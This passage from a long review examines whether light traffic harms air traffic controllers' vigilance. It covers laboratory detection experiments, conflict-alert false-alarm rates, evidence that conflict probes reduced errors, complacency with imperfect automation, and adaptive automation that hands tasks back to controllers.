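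The same experiment also tested complacency. Eight of the controllers corrected each altitude themselves. The other eight pressed the button and then served as a backup in case the computer failed to correct the altitude, which it never did. The backup group was somewhat slower, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and each group missed only one event. With eight people in each group, only a very large difference (about one and a half standard deviations) would have had a good chance of reaching significance, so the result is weak evidence that being a backup does no harm. Thackray and Touchstone also suspected that even the controllers who corrected the altitudes had so little to do that the backup role couldn't be much more passive.

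### Controllers watching real errors

Endsley and Rodgers also tested what the controllers knew about the traffic in their replays of 14 real errors from the Atlanta centre. They stopped each ten-minute replay and blanked the screen twice, two minutes before separation was lost and at the moment it was lost. Each time, the controllers marked every aircraft they could remember on an empty map, filled in its details and named any pairs that had lost separation or were about to.

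On average, the controllers marked 67 per cent of the aircraft. They gave the correct altitude for 60 per cent of those they marked, the correct heading for 48 per cent and the correct speed for 28 per cent. They did worse on nearly all these measures as the number of aircraft rose, and the decline was steep above about eight to ten aircraft. The errors Murphy and Shapiro studied also peaked at about that number, though partly because controllers spent more time handling that many aircraft.

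On average, the controllers correctly named 86 per cent of the pairs with a separation problem, whether there were few aircraft or many. They seem to have kept track of the information that mattered most at the expense of the rest. The scoring was generous, because the researchers didn't penalise controllers for naming pairs that were in no danger.

The report also gives results for each error, so quiet and busy cases can be compared directly. Four controllers watched each replay. The traffic count is the number of aircraft in the sector when the original error happened, and it is known for ten of the 14 errors.

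| Aircraft in the sector | Errors replayed | Viewers who saw the problem two minutes before | Viewers who saw it when it happened | Original controllers who were aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 4 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 2 of 4 |
| 7 or 8 | 2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 2 |
| 10 to 14 | 4 | 3 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 2 of 4 |

Viewers foresaw errors about equally well in quiet and busy sectors. In the quiet ones, they failed to foresee most of the errors even though they had only a few aircraft to watch. That may not have been their fault, because in many replays the two aircraft were probably not yet on conflicting courses two minutes before the error. In one of the four quiet cases, the controller had turned an aircraft too late to make room for another that was descending slowly. In another, a pilot misheard an instruction while the controller was attending to something else. Fourteen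 errors are too few for firm conclusions, but there is no sign here that errors are easier or harder to foresee in quiet traffic than in busy traffic.

### Controlling traffic and only watching it

The people in these experiments mostly watched traffic that someone or something else controlled, but a controller in a quiet sector with three aircraft on the screen still decides where they go, talks to the pilots and remembers the instructions. Having few decisions to make may do more harm than having few aircraft.

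Endsley and Rodgers compared their controllers with trainees whom Mogford and Tansley had tested in 1991 with a similar method. The trainees, who were controlling simulated traffic, remembered 82 per cent of headings, 73 per cent of altitudes and 53 per cent of speeds, far more than the experienced controllers, who only watched replays. But the replays were unusually busy, averaging about 13 aircraft when about 8 was normal at Atlanta, and the two studies may have scored the answers differently. The experienced controllers also hadn't given any of the instructions themselves, and they knew in only 23 per cent of cases that an aircraft hadn't finished carrying one out.

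Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of reduced involvement in en route air traffic control*, compared controlling traffic with only monitoring it, at lower and higher loads, in a single experiment. Controllers practised on an invented high-altitude sector for four 40-minute sessions, then worked four 30-minute scenarios. They knew less about the situation when monitoring, especially under high load. They also rated their workload lower when monitoring.

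The controllers knew less about the traffic when they watched it than when they controlled it, but they believed they understood it equally well. A controller who feels less busy and equally well informed has no reason to look harder or ask for a colleague, so controllers may be the last to notice the problem even though they are best placed to detect it. The gap appeared in scenarios of only 30 minutes, but attention can fade within that time in simple watch-keeping tasks, so a vigilance decrement, rather than the lack of involvement, may explain part of it.

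In a 2001 experiment, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman also found that controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they monitored traffic than when they controlled it. A 1961 experiment by Adams and colleagues, described by Thackray and Touchstone, points in the same direction. People watched a simulated surveillance display for three hours. Those who only reported changes got worse over time, but those who also had to judge the type and location of each change did not.

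These results partly support the underload idea, but not the claim that the danger comes from having few aircraft. Controllers did worse when monitoring than when controlling, and in Willems and Truitt's experiment they did worst when monitoring more traffic. A controller who passively watches 15 aircraft is probably in a worse position than one who actively handles three.

### How much do these experiments say about a quiet sector?

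None of the experiments reproduced a very quiet sector. The FAA's radar displays had at least four aircraft, and the researchers gave every group the same number of events. In the 1985 experiment, students with 8 aircraft and students with 16 both had twelve same-altitude pairs to find each hour. Real sectors have fewer conflicts when they have fewer aircraft, so the students with 8 aircraft found a match in far more of their comparisons than they would have in real traffic.

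Jerison and Pickett argued in 1964 that people keep looking when looking is rewarded and gradually stop when it isn't. Thackray and colleagues thought this could explain why only their group with 16 aircraft slowed down, since those students had to check more labels for every event they found. The theory also fits Howell's result that more frequent events removed the decline. It doesn't explain why the groups tested by Adams and colleagues slowed equally with 6 and 36 symbols. If the theory is right, a controller with three aircraft and one conflict in an evening could detect conflicts less well than any of the students, and the experiments would have missed this.

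Twelve conflicts an hour is also far more than controllers normally see. In the routine traffic that Pfleiderer and colleagues sampled at Indianapolis, software projected about three crossing flight paths an hour in each sector, and many of those aircraft would have been safely separated by altitude. The 999s and Xs stood for failures of a highly automated system, which should be rarer still in practice. Most vigilance researchers would expect people to do worse when events are this rare, so the laboratory miss rates are probably too low for that kind of monitoring.

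Other features of the experiments raise the miss rates. The students had about 20 minutes of practice in the 1985 version of the task, and nobody's safety depended on them. All the aircraft in that version flew at the same speed on two fixed paths, so the students could find conflicts by comparing numbers, without judging where two aircraft would be in six minutes. Controllers build up a picture of the traffic by accepting each aircraft and talking to its pilot, but the students had no such help and no colleague working with them.

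The participants knew that the researchers were recording them, and in 1990 they could win money. They probably tried harder than they would on an ordinary night, and one of the main ways quiet traffic might do harm is by leading people to relax their standards. No experiment lasted more than two hours a day or was designed to test people in the early morning after a short sleep. Where the researchers report the time of day, the sessions were in the morning or afternoon.

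The National Research Council warned that no single pattern of vigilance is typical of controllers, because the work differs so much between en route centres, approach control and towers. These experiments all used radar displays, so they have little bearing on a tower controller like the one at Lexington, who needed to look out of a window at an aircraft he had no reason to worry about.

In experiments from 1985, 1988 and 1994, students watching 16 aircraft missed more same-altitude pairs as a session went on, and in 1994 this happened on each of the three days. The 1985 and 1988 miss rates were almost identical, at about 4 to 5 per cent in the first hour and 13 per cent in the second. In all three experiments, detection of obvious signals hardly declined. But the experiments came from the same laboratory and used versions of the same task, so the results may depend on features of that laboratory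 or task.

There is less evidence comparing quiet and busy screens. Only the 1985 experiment compared missed conflicts with 8 and 16 aircraft, and the 1977 results for simple signals are consistent with it. The most useful experiment on underload would give controllers three or four aircraft and one conflict in a two-hour session, both at night and in the daytime. It would be expensive because each session would yield so little data. Twenty people in the 1985 design produced 480 chances to miss an event, while twenty controllers with one conflict each would produce 20.

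## Do conflict alerts protect a controller who has stopped searching?

Working controllers, like some of the students in the FAA's radar experiments, have an alarm for conflicts they miss. Conflict alert warns them about two minutes before two aircraft lose separation, and a conflict probe predicts conflicts further ahead. Both tools can catch a conflict for a controller who has stopped searching a quiet screen. But that controller depends entirely on them, while an attentive controller may also spot the conflict unaided, and experiments suggest that people miss more when they rely on an aid that usually works.

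### How the software predicts a conflict

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) outlines how the FAA's conflict alert systems work. The software uses radar tracks to project the positions of two aircraft forward to a set look-ahead time, and calculates the distance between them at each point along the way. If that distance falls to the required separation or less, the alert goes off. The real algorithms are much more complicated because they must also allow for noise in the radar data and for aircraft that are already turning.

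Suppose the look-ahead time is two minutes and the minimum distance is 5 miles. Two aircraft flying straight at each other, each at 480 knots, close at 16 miles a minute, so the alert goes off when they are 37 miles apart. If one aircraft is overtaking another at 60 knots faster, they close at 1 mile a minute and the alert goes off at 7 miles.

The look-ahead time must be long enough for the controller to notice the alert, read the altitudes, decide what to do and speak to a pilot, and for the pilot to act on the instruction. Allendoerfer and colleagues put the minimum at 20 seconds, and probably more, since the radio exchange alone takes about 11 seconds on average.

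A longer look-ahead time gives the controller more time to respond but produces more false alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe two aircraft heading for the same point from opposite directions, one of which will turn away in 12 seconds. The software doesn't use the flight plan, so it projects both aircraft straight ahead and sets off an alert for a conflict that will never happen. With a shorter look-ahead time, the aircraft would have turned before the software predicted a conflict. But a shorter time also makes some alerts for real conflicts come too late to prevent a loss of separation. Designers accept many false alerts because a missed conflict is far more dangerous than a needless warning.

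A conflict probe uses flight plans and the clearances that controllers have entered, so it can take account of a planned turn. If a controller gives an instruction by radio and doesn't enter it, the probe works from the wrong path. Controllers can also use the FAA's probe, the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), to try out a change of route or altitude before they issue it. Predictions are less certain the further ahead they reach. An aircraft flying 10 knots faster than expected is a third of a mile from its predicted position after two minutes and more than 3 miles from it after twenty.

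### Why most alerts are false or unneeded

Even accurate software produces mostly false alerts when real conflicts are rare. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is genuine:

P(conflict | alert) = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the proportion of aircraft pairs that will lose separation unless someone acts, s is the proportion of those pairs that set off an alert, and f is the proportion of harmless pairs that set one off.

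In an invented example, software checks 10,000 pairs of aircraft that pass fairly close to each other, and 100 of them will lose separation if the controller does nothing. The alert goes off for 95 per cent of the conflicts that the controller hasn't already resolved (s = 0.95) and for 1 per cent of the harmless pairs (f = 0.01). An attentive controller resolves 98 of the 100 conflicts early, which leaves two in 10,000 pairs (p = 0.0002). Only about 2 per cent of the alerts are genuine. If engineers cut the false-alert rate to 0.1 per cent, that share would rise only to 16 per cent.

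The table shows what happens when the controller searches less. It assumes that the controller resolves every conflict that sets off an alert.

| Conflicts the controller resolves early | Conflicts left | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Losses of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 of 100 | 2 | 1.9 | 100 | 2% | 0.1 |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 47.5 | 99.5 | 32% | 2.5 |
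| None | 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% | 5 |

A controller who never searches loses separation 50 times as often as an attentive one, even though the software works equally well for both. The alerts also look more useful to the controller who doesn't search, because about half of them are genuine. A large share of needless alerts may therefore mean the controller is doing the job well.

The true gap is probably smaller than fiftyfold. The few conflicts an attentive controller misses are likely to be awkward ones, such as those caused by an aircraft turning without warning, and software also predicts these badly. An inattentive controller also misses ordinary conflicts between aircraft in straight and level flight, which software predicts well.

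Genuine alerts can be extremely rare. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 short-term conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace. Expert reviewers classified all but two as false, so a controller there could work for months without seeing a genuine one.

### What controllers did when an alert went off

The FAA study by Allendoerfer and colleagues followed a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006, in which controllers seemed not to have seen, heard or properly responded to a warning. The NTSB had also investigated 11 accidents between 2002 and 2006 and concluded that controllers had missed a warning or failed to act on it in each. It asked the FAA to redesign its alerts.

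The researchers collected 1,573 conflict alerts from en route centres and terminal facilities. None led to an operational error. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about one error in 500 alerts, so the result is consistent with the accidents the NTSB investigated.

For 607 of the alerts, the researchers could compare voice recordings with the computer logs to see whether and when the controller had acted.

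| | En route centres | Terminal facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts examined | 231 | 376 |
| No recorded response from the controller | 62% | 44% |
| Estimated share that was unneeded | 87% | 81% |

Where controllers did respond, 67 per cent of the aircraft received the first response before the alert began. The estimates in the last row correspond to the alerts with no response plus about two-thirds of the rest. In a larger sample, 31 per cent of en route alerts lasted no more than one radar update (12 seconds), too short for a controller's response to have ended them. About half of the aircraft in en route alerts had a special status, such as military aircraft training together, and often flew close to each other by arrangement.

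These estimates may be too high. Controllers' most common response was to tell a pilot about nearby traffic, and they gave a new heading, altitude, speed or route to only about a third of the aircraft that received any response. A controller who mentioned the traffic 90 seconds earlier may still benefit from an alert that prompts a second look. The researchers also couldn't tell what a controller knew when the alert went off. If a controller never noticed an alert that turned out to be harmless, that would count as evidence that the alert was unneeded.

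Controllers who hadn't acted before the alert took a median of 78 seconds to tell a pilot about the traffic and 88 seconds to give an instruction. Allendoerfer and colleagues thought that controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed. Waiting is reasonable for a controller who has been following both aircraft. For one who first learns of a conflict from the alert, an 88-second delay would use up most of a two-minute warning.

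### Do false alerts lead controllers to ignore true ones?

People in other fields respond more slowly to real alarms when most alarms are false, an effect known as "cry wolf". Hospital staff, for example, no longer respond to every alarm. Allendoerfer and colleagues expected controllers to react in the same way. They also had an example of what people can do when alarms irritate them. After an accident, investigators found that someone had muffled a loudspeaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape.

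The direct evidence from radar rooms is more reassuring. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks surrounding 497 conflict alerts at five facilities and judged 47 per cent of them false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts, respond to them late or lose separation. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert went off, as the FAA team had also found.

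Wickens and colleagues compared only five facilities, so they could have missed a modest effect. Any effect on the few controllers who depend on the alert would be even harder to find, since most controllers had already seen the conflict. Wickens and colleagues' false-alert rate of 47 per cent is lower than the FAA team's estimates, probably because they counted an alert as true if the conflict was real, even when the controller was already dealing with it.

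Allendoerfer and colleagues doubted that conflict alerts helped controllers much, citing a rule of thumb from other fields that people do better without an aid that is right less than 70 per cent of the time. But the rule applies to people who rely on the aid. In the example above, only 2 per cent of the attentive controller's alerts are genuine, yet they prevent 95 per cent of the losses of separation that would otherwise occur. Whether that is worth about a hundred needless interruptions depends on how much each one distracts the controller, which should be little in a quiet sector.

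### Errors before and after the conflict probe

It is hard to measure how many errors conflict alert has prevented, because the FAA installed it before software began to record errors automatically. URET came later, and the centres adopted it at different times.

Murphy estimated that URET prevented 112.5 errors a year at five centres. For each centre, he fitted one curve of error rate against aircraft count to data from before URET and another to data from afterwards. He then applied both curves to the traffic the sectors handled after URET arrived, and took the difference between the two totals as the number of errors avoided. Growth in traffic therefore can't distort his estimate as it distorts raw counts.

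| Centre | Months with URET | Actual errors | Predicted by the later curve | Predicted by the earlier curve | Errors avoided a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 39 | 174 | 190.4 | 331.0 | 43.3 |
| Chicago | 27 | 95 | 97.5 | 163.8 | 29.5 |
| Kansas City | 47 | 102 | 105.4 | 173.1 | 17.3 |
| Minneapolis | 24 | 21 | 20.0 | 42.9 | 11.5 |
| Denver | 22 | 28 | 28.4 | 48.6 | 11.0 |

The later curves predict 42 per cent fewer errors than the earlier ones. Replacing the later curves with the actual errors would raise the estimate to about 119 a year.

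The fall could partly be regression to the mean. A centre may have a high error rate in one period partly through bad luck, and its rate will then tend to fall whatever managers do. The three centres with the highest rates before URET (Washington, Chicago and Cleveland) all had significant falls afterwards, as regression to the mean would produce. But luck alone is unlikely to explain falls of about 40 per cent at Washington and Chicago, because a count of 150 errors typically varies by chance by only about 12 either way, or 8 per cent. Predicted errors also fell by more than half at Minneapolis, even though it seems to have had one of the lowest rates. The counts at Minneapolis and Denver are small, though, so chance could account for more of the change there.

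Murphy also compared error rates before and after URET at 17 centres. Six had a statistically significant fall and none had a significant rise. At the confidence level he used, chance would produce a significant fall at about one centre in 20, far fewer than the six in 17 he found.

Other changes during those years are a bigger problem. The FAA reported 28 per cent fewer domestic errors after it halved the vertical minimum at cruising heights in January 2005. Murphy's data run to March 2006, so they include about 15 months at each centre after that change. If the new minimum cut errors by 28 per cent in those months, it would account for about 35 of the 112 errors avoided a year and leave about 77 for URET. This correction is rough because the 28 per cent may include some of URET's effect.

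The timing is some evidence that URET helped. Murphy's data with URET start about two years earlier at Kansas City than at Denver, but the predicted errors fell by about 40 per cent at both. A single national change is less likely to have produced similar falls at both centres, though a steady national decline could have. The best test would compare centres that had URET with centres that did not yet have it in the same months. Murphy plotted the two groups side by side but didn't calculate the difference between them.

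Even if URET prevented most of these errors, it may not have done so by predicting conflicts. Murphy thought that it gave controllers more time to observe and plan by reducing the time they spent on tasks such as handling paper flight strips. That would help a busy controller much more than one with three aircraft. At four of the five centres, the error rate fell proportionally more in busy sectors than in quiet ones after URET arrived, but Chicago had the opposite pattern. Murphy's curves also start at three aircraft, so his estimate does not cover the quietest sectors.

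### What happens when the aid misses a conflict

Operators may also become complacent about a tool that works nearly all the time and check it too rarely, which could affect how they respond when it fails. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, this complacency affects experts as well as novices and is more likely when the system is highly reliable.

Complacency is hard to demonstrate, because checking a reliable tool less often than an unreliable one can be sensible when the time is better spent elsewhere. To show it, researchers need a standard for how often people should check, or at least evidence that people do worse when the tool fails than they do without it.

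In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced controllers with and without an aid that predicted conflicts. The simulated traffic followed "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots would share responsibility for decisions with controllers. The aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload when it worked properly. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than when they had no aid.

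In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) also found that controllers detected conflicts sooner and more accurately with a reliable aid than without one, but that an imperfect aid significantly worsened their performance. An aid that missed conflicts seemed to do slightly more harm than one that gave false alarms, although the difference was only marginally significant. The controllers' eye movements to the aircraft whose pilots were choosing their own routes did not differ. Like the FAA's film of students who missed a conflict while scanning the display, this suggests that people can keep looking at the traffic while examining it less closely.

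These experiments may overstate the danger for a controller in a quiet sector, because failures are much more common in a short simulation than at work. They may also understate it, because people become warier after seeing a tool fail, and a single failure after long reliable service is harder to handle.

Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, tested this in a simulation where software detected and resolved conflicts but failed once. Participants' trust in the software grew as time passed without a failure, and they reported feeling less engaged than people who worked without it. Their workload fell, but they didn't use the spare capacity to do their other tasks better.

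The researchers also told participants how reliable to expect the software to be. Participants were better at noticing the failure when it came at a time when they expected the software to be less reliable. They could evidently still detect the conflict, and missed it at least partly because they didn't expect to have to detect it themselves. So telling controllers when a tool is likely to fail may help more than a general reminder to stay vigilant, but only if the weakness is predictable and controllers believe the warning.

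How much the software does also matters. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students each worked three half-hour sessions with a median of eight aircraft in the sector. For half of them, software resolved conflicts automatically. For the rest, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students had to judge which pairs would get too close. Both versions failed on six of 30 conflicts.

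Students whose software resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the ones it missed than students who judged highlighted pairs themselves, but they fixed about as many. Judging the pairs probably kept the second group involved, and that involvement also led them to give more false alarms.

Students in this experiment were less likely to fix a conflict the software had missed when they rated their workload or fatigue higher than usual for them. Griffiths and colleagues noted that the workload result contradicts the usual claim that people miss failures because automation leaves them with too little to do. But a sector with a median of eight aircraft is not quiet, and software that fails on one conflict in five gives people a good reason to keep checking. The experiment therefore covers only a moderate range of workload, and a controller waiting for one failure a year may behave differently.

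A conflict detection tool may also displace searching because controllers have to divide their visual attention between looking for conflicts themselves and examining the possible conflicts the tool presents. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) suggest this in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, a study of losses of separation in Swedish airspace in 2011 and 2012 that happened although the tool was working as designed. A controller with a long list of predicted conflicts to examine could miss something without having become complacent. In *Human-automation Collaboration Strategies*, Lundberg, Svensson and colleagues (2015) later tracked controllers' eyes during competence checks to measure how much attention they gave to two such tools. The trade-off should matter less in light traffic, when controllers have time both to search and to examine the tool's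 predictions.

### When the alert replaces the search

A conflict alert is a reliable backup as long as the controller would usually have found the conflict without it. The recordings from 2007 suggest this was generally true in American radar rooms, since controllers made most of their responses before the alert. Allendoerfer and colleagues didn't think controllers relied too much on alerts, but warned that this could change as the software improved.

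Researchers could use the same recordings to check whether light traffic changes this. They would sort real conflicts by aircraft count and calculate the share in which the controller first acted after the alert. If that share were higher with three aircraft than with eight, controllers in quiet sectors would be waiting for the software to find conflicts. Losses of separation would not increase until the alert failed, so error counts alone would not reveal the change for a long time.

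With few other aircraft to deal with, a controller who depends on alerts has time to respond and plenty of room to turn or climb one of the two aircraft in conflict. A controller with fifteen aircraft may have to find a new path that doesn't create another conflict. But even in quiet traffic, a controller who hasn't been following the two aircraft may have to work out where they are going and which instruction is safe.

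The alert also protects only against conflicts that the software can predict, and only while it is working. A radar-based alert can stay silent when an aircraft has no working transponder or a jet is lined up on the wrong runway. At Überlingen, maintenance work had switched off the visual alert and the controller didn't realise it. A controller who was searching could still have found that conflict, but one who was waiting for an alert would have taken the silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

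Controllers were unaware of about three-quarters of the developing errors that Rodgers and Nye studied, even though every en route centre had conflict alert by then. Conflict alert therefore often failed to make controllers aware of a conflict in time, but a sample made up only of errors can't show how many others it prevented.

### The tools in 2026

*Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes how controllers in upper airspace use conflict detection software that works from the clearances they have issued. They are trained never to rely solely on a tool when making a decision. They learn from experience and from colleagues which unusual situations the software handles badly, and they compare its output with other tools when in doubt. This is close to what Bowden and colleagues found helpful, because it gives controllers specific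 reasons to check. But checking a doubtful prediction is easier than noticing a conflict the software has not predicted, and controllers have little reason to doubt the software when it shows no conflict.

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that, after more than 50 years of research, many support systems are in use around the world but none automates the controller's decision-making. In this respect, controllers are closer to the students who judged highlighted pairs than to those whose software resolved conflicts for them.

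Some newer tools are for supervisors. SafeTeam's *Human-machine collaboration in en-route operations* (2025) describes Sierra5, an assistant that forecasts how complex the traffic in each sector will be under different ways of merging and splitting the airspace. The supervisor chooses among them. The forecasts could help a supervisor split a merged sector before traffic builds up, but they don't warn a controller that two aircraft are in conflict.

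Researchers are also trying to extend conflict warnings beyond radar. *AIRHILT* (2025) presents an open simulation environment that combines radio calls, views from tower and aircraft cameras, and the positions that aircraft broadcast. Its example warning system transcribes the radio calls, detects aircraft in the images and passes the results to a large language model, which makes the final decision. The researchers have reported only preliminary figures for how quickly it gives a warning.

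Combining these sources might one day catch mistakes like the one at Lexington, where radar-based conflict alert did not help. But wrong-runway take-offs are far rarer than conflicts in the air, so it would be difficult to keep false warnings from outnumbering real ones. If one take-off in a million used the wrong runway and the system gave a false warning once in 10,000 take-offs, about 99 per cent of its warnings would be false.

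## Can automation help by handing work back when traffic is light?

People tend to check traffic less closely when software usually finds the conflicts for them. One remedy is to hand some of the work back from time to time. Adaptive automation takes over or returns tasks according to the operator's current load or state. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal as keeping the operator's workload within a suitable range, so the software should do more when the workload is heavy and less when it is light.

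Researchers have mostly tested giving controllers extra help when traffic is heavy. Few experiments have tested handing work back to people who have too little to do, and none of those described here used a sector with only a few aircraft.

### How the software decides what to hand over

Designers have to choose what triggers a change, which task moves, who approves the move and how to keep the software from switching back and forth. The table lists the usual triggers and the problem each would pose in a quiet sector.

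| Trigger | When work returns to the controller | Difficulty in a quiet sector |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft count | The count falls below a set number | Four aircraft can be easy or hard work |
| Schedule | At fixed times | The controller may already be alert, or busy with something else |
| Performance | The controller misses things or slows down | Light traffic gives little performance to measure |
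| Brain or eye signals | The signals suggest low alertness | The signals may not show whether the controller would spot a conflict |

Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, give a full set of rules for the COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA), a European research project. The software rates the traffic, the load of routine tasks and the controller's need for support as low (1), medium (2) or high (3). It estimates the need for support from physiological and behavioural signals. It rates each of the three as it is now and as it is likely to be shortly, and combines the two ratings:

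score = w₁ × current rating + w₂ × predicted rating

The weights w₁ and w₂ add to 1, and the highest of the three scores determines how much the software does. In manual mode, the controller keeps every task and the software only provides information. In the middle mode, the software offers to take a task and the controller must approve. In the strongest mode, the software takes the task and notifies the controller, who has a short time to veto it.

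Separate thresholds for switching up and down keep the mode stable. Suppose the two weights are equal, and the middle mode starts at a score of 2.5 and ends at 1.5. If traffic is medium now and the forecast is high, the score is 2.5 and the software starts offering help. If the forecast then drops to medium, the score falls to 2, which is still above 1.5, so the help continues. With a single threshold at 2.5, the help would start and stop each time the forecast moved between medium and high. The score must also stay beyond a threshold for a minimum time before the mode changes.

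The rules also limit which tasks can move between the controller and the software. The software may handle routine jobs such as a change of transponder code, but the controller always keeps conflict detection and separation. The limit depends on the purpose of an action, so the software may suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic but not to keep two aircraft apart.

These rules work less well for underload. Fatigue and low vigilance can raise the rating for need of support, just as overwork can, so the formula, taken literally, would have the software offer to take work away from a drowsy controller in an almost empty sector. Veyrié and colleagues say that this rating supports more automation when traffic or task load is also high, which would avoid the problem. But no rule gives extra work to a controller who has too little. The software can at most return to manual mode, in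 which the controller does the ordinary job.

### Returning a task for ten minutes

The simplest version hands work back at a set time. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people flew a simulated aircraft for three 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task, managed the fuel and watched for failures in the software that monitored the engine readings. In the first 40 minutes, every group missed most of the failures.

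One group then did the engine task themselves for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, before the software took over again. In a second group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. Control groups left the task to the software throughout. The first two groups detected significantly more failures afterwards.

This is good evidence that a short spell of doing a task can make people better at supervising it, and a fixed schedule was enough to produce the benefit. But the participants had two other tasks competing for their attention, so they probably missed failures because they were looking elsewhere. That makes the experiment more relevant to complacency in a busy cockpit than to boredom in a quiet sector. The ten minutes may also have worked mainly as a reminder that the engine readings mattered, since Mackworth's observers improved for a while after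 just a telephone message.

### Returning work to controllers who only watch

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, came closest to testing this remedy for underload. Fourteen professional Italian controllers supervised simulated traffic at Munich airport, with about 100 aircraft in each 45-minute run. At the high level of automation, software sent most of the instructions and resolved conflicts, and controllers had to intervene only if separation was at risk.

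At the low level, the controllers worked a larger sector and accepted aircraft, gave instructions and dealt with conflicts themselves. The display highlighted any aircraft that had flown 1.5 nautical miles (about 30 seconds at 180 knots) since they last looked at it. Questions about the traffic also appeared on the screen.

Each controller worked one run with automation fixed at the high level and one in which the level could change. In the second run, software calculated a vigilance score between 0 and 1 from scalp electrode readings. Every five minutes, it chose the low level if the score had been mostly low and the high level if it had been mostly high.

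| Measure | Fixed high automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Share of time at low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in score from first to last five minutes | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| Self-rated workload | 38 | 43 |

The differences in average score and in time at low vigilance were statistically significant, but the difference in workload was not. Controllers also reported slightly fewer stray thoughts with adaptive automation, but that difference could be due to chance.

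The vigilance score is a weak point. The software learned each controller's patterns of high and low vigilance from a 15-minute practice run. It used the first five minutes, when an experimenter's questions kept the controller attentive, as the example of high vigilance, and the last five as the example of low vigilance. A high score therefore means that the controller's brain activity resembled the start of the practice run. Giving controllers instructions to issue and questions to answer may well produce that pattern without making them better at noticing a conflict.

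The eye-tracking results are inconclusive. With adaptive automation, controllers looked at new aircraft slightly sooner and made fewer separate glances per second. Di Flumeri and colleagues interpreted the fewer glances as more careful looking, but acknowledged that more glances could also mean closer monitoring.

Di Flumeri and colleagues had no measure of how well the controllers did the job, because the software did most of it. A stronger test would have the software miss a conflict in each run and compare how many controllers caught it. The experiment also lacked a run in which the automation changed at random times, so we can't tell whether the brain signals improved the timing or any spell of manual work would have done as well. The researchers recommended such a comparison, and Parasuraman's result with a fixed schedule is a good reason to make it.

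The division of work could also change at each five-minute check, up to eight times in a run. Sudden changes in load can themselves impair performance, although experimental results differ on how often they do.

### Help that arrives only when controllers are busy

In the other experiments with controllers, automation came on when the load was high. In 1997 Brian Hilburn and colleagues gave controllers a tool that advised on descents, either all the time or only when traffic was heavy. Measurements of pupils and heart rate suggested that workload was lower when the tool came on only in heavy traffic.

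Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, used brain signals to trigger the automation instead. Twelve student controllers near the end of their training worked two 15-minute scenarios, each with five easy minutes, a transition and five hard minutes. When their measured workload was high, the display hid less important alerts and irrelevant aircraft, marked the aircraft whose pilot was calling and made collision alerts more noticeable. These aids were available in only one of the two scenarios.

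The aids came on more often in the hard minutes than in the easy ones. With the aids available, measured workload in the hard minutes was significantly lower and the students handled the controls faster. The students also rated their workload lower, but the difference was not significant.

In the easy minutes, measured workload was the same in both scenarios. Aricò and colleagues present this as a success, because help at quiet times could have left the students with too little to do. But the system didn't add any work at those times, so the experiment shows at most that this system didn't make underload worse, not that adaptive automation relieves it. The experiment also didn't compare brain signals with a simple aircraft count, which might have switched on the aids at about the same times.

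*Adaptive automation based on air traffic controller decision making* describes a system that assesses the quality of the controller's decisions and intervenes before workload rises. It improved efficiency and safety compared with manual control. Poor decisions could in principle indicate boredom as well as overwork, but a sector with one conflict in an evening produces very few decisions to assess.

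### Which tasks should change hands?

Controllers gather information, analyse it, make a decision and carry it out. Clamann, Wright and Kaber (2002) automated each of these stages separately in a simplified air traffic simulation, with the automation switching on and off. People coped better when the automation gathered information or carried out actions than when it planned and made decisions.

This makes sense, because a controller can start a clerical job right away but has to work out what the software was trying to do before taking back the planning. *Situation Awareness Implications of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing* describes two further experiments with the same four stages in a simulated approach facility. The experiments were partly meant to develop a trigger based on what controllers knew about the traffic. Such a trigger would suit underload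 better than most, since a controller who has lost track of some aircraft needs to become more involved.

However, the tasks that are easiest to hand back may help the least. Typing in transponder codes gives a controller something to do, but it doesn't require comparing the paths of two aircraft. Searching for conflicts and planning keep the controller thinking about the traffic, but they are the hardest tasks to take over partway through.

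### The European assistants

No air traffic service appears to use software that returns tasks to controllers in quiet periods. The closest project, CODA, is still a research prototype. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, puts it at technology readiness level 2, the second-lowest of nine levels.

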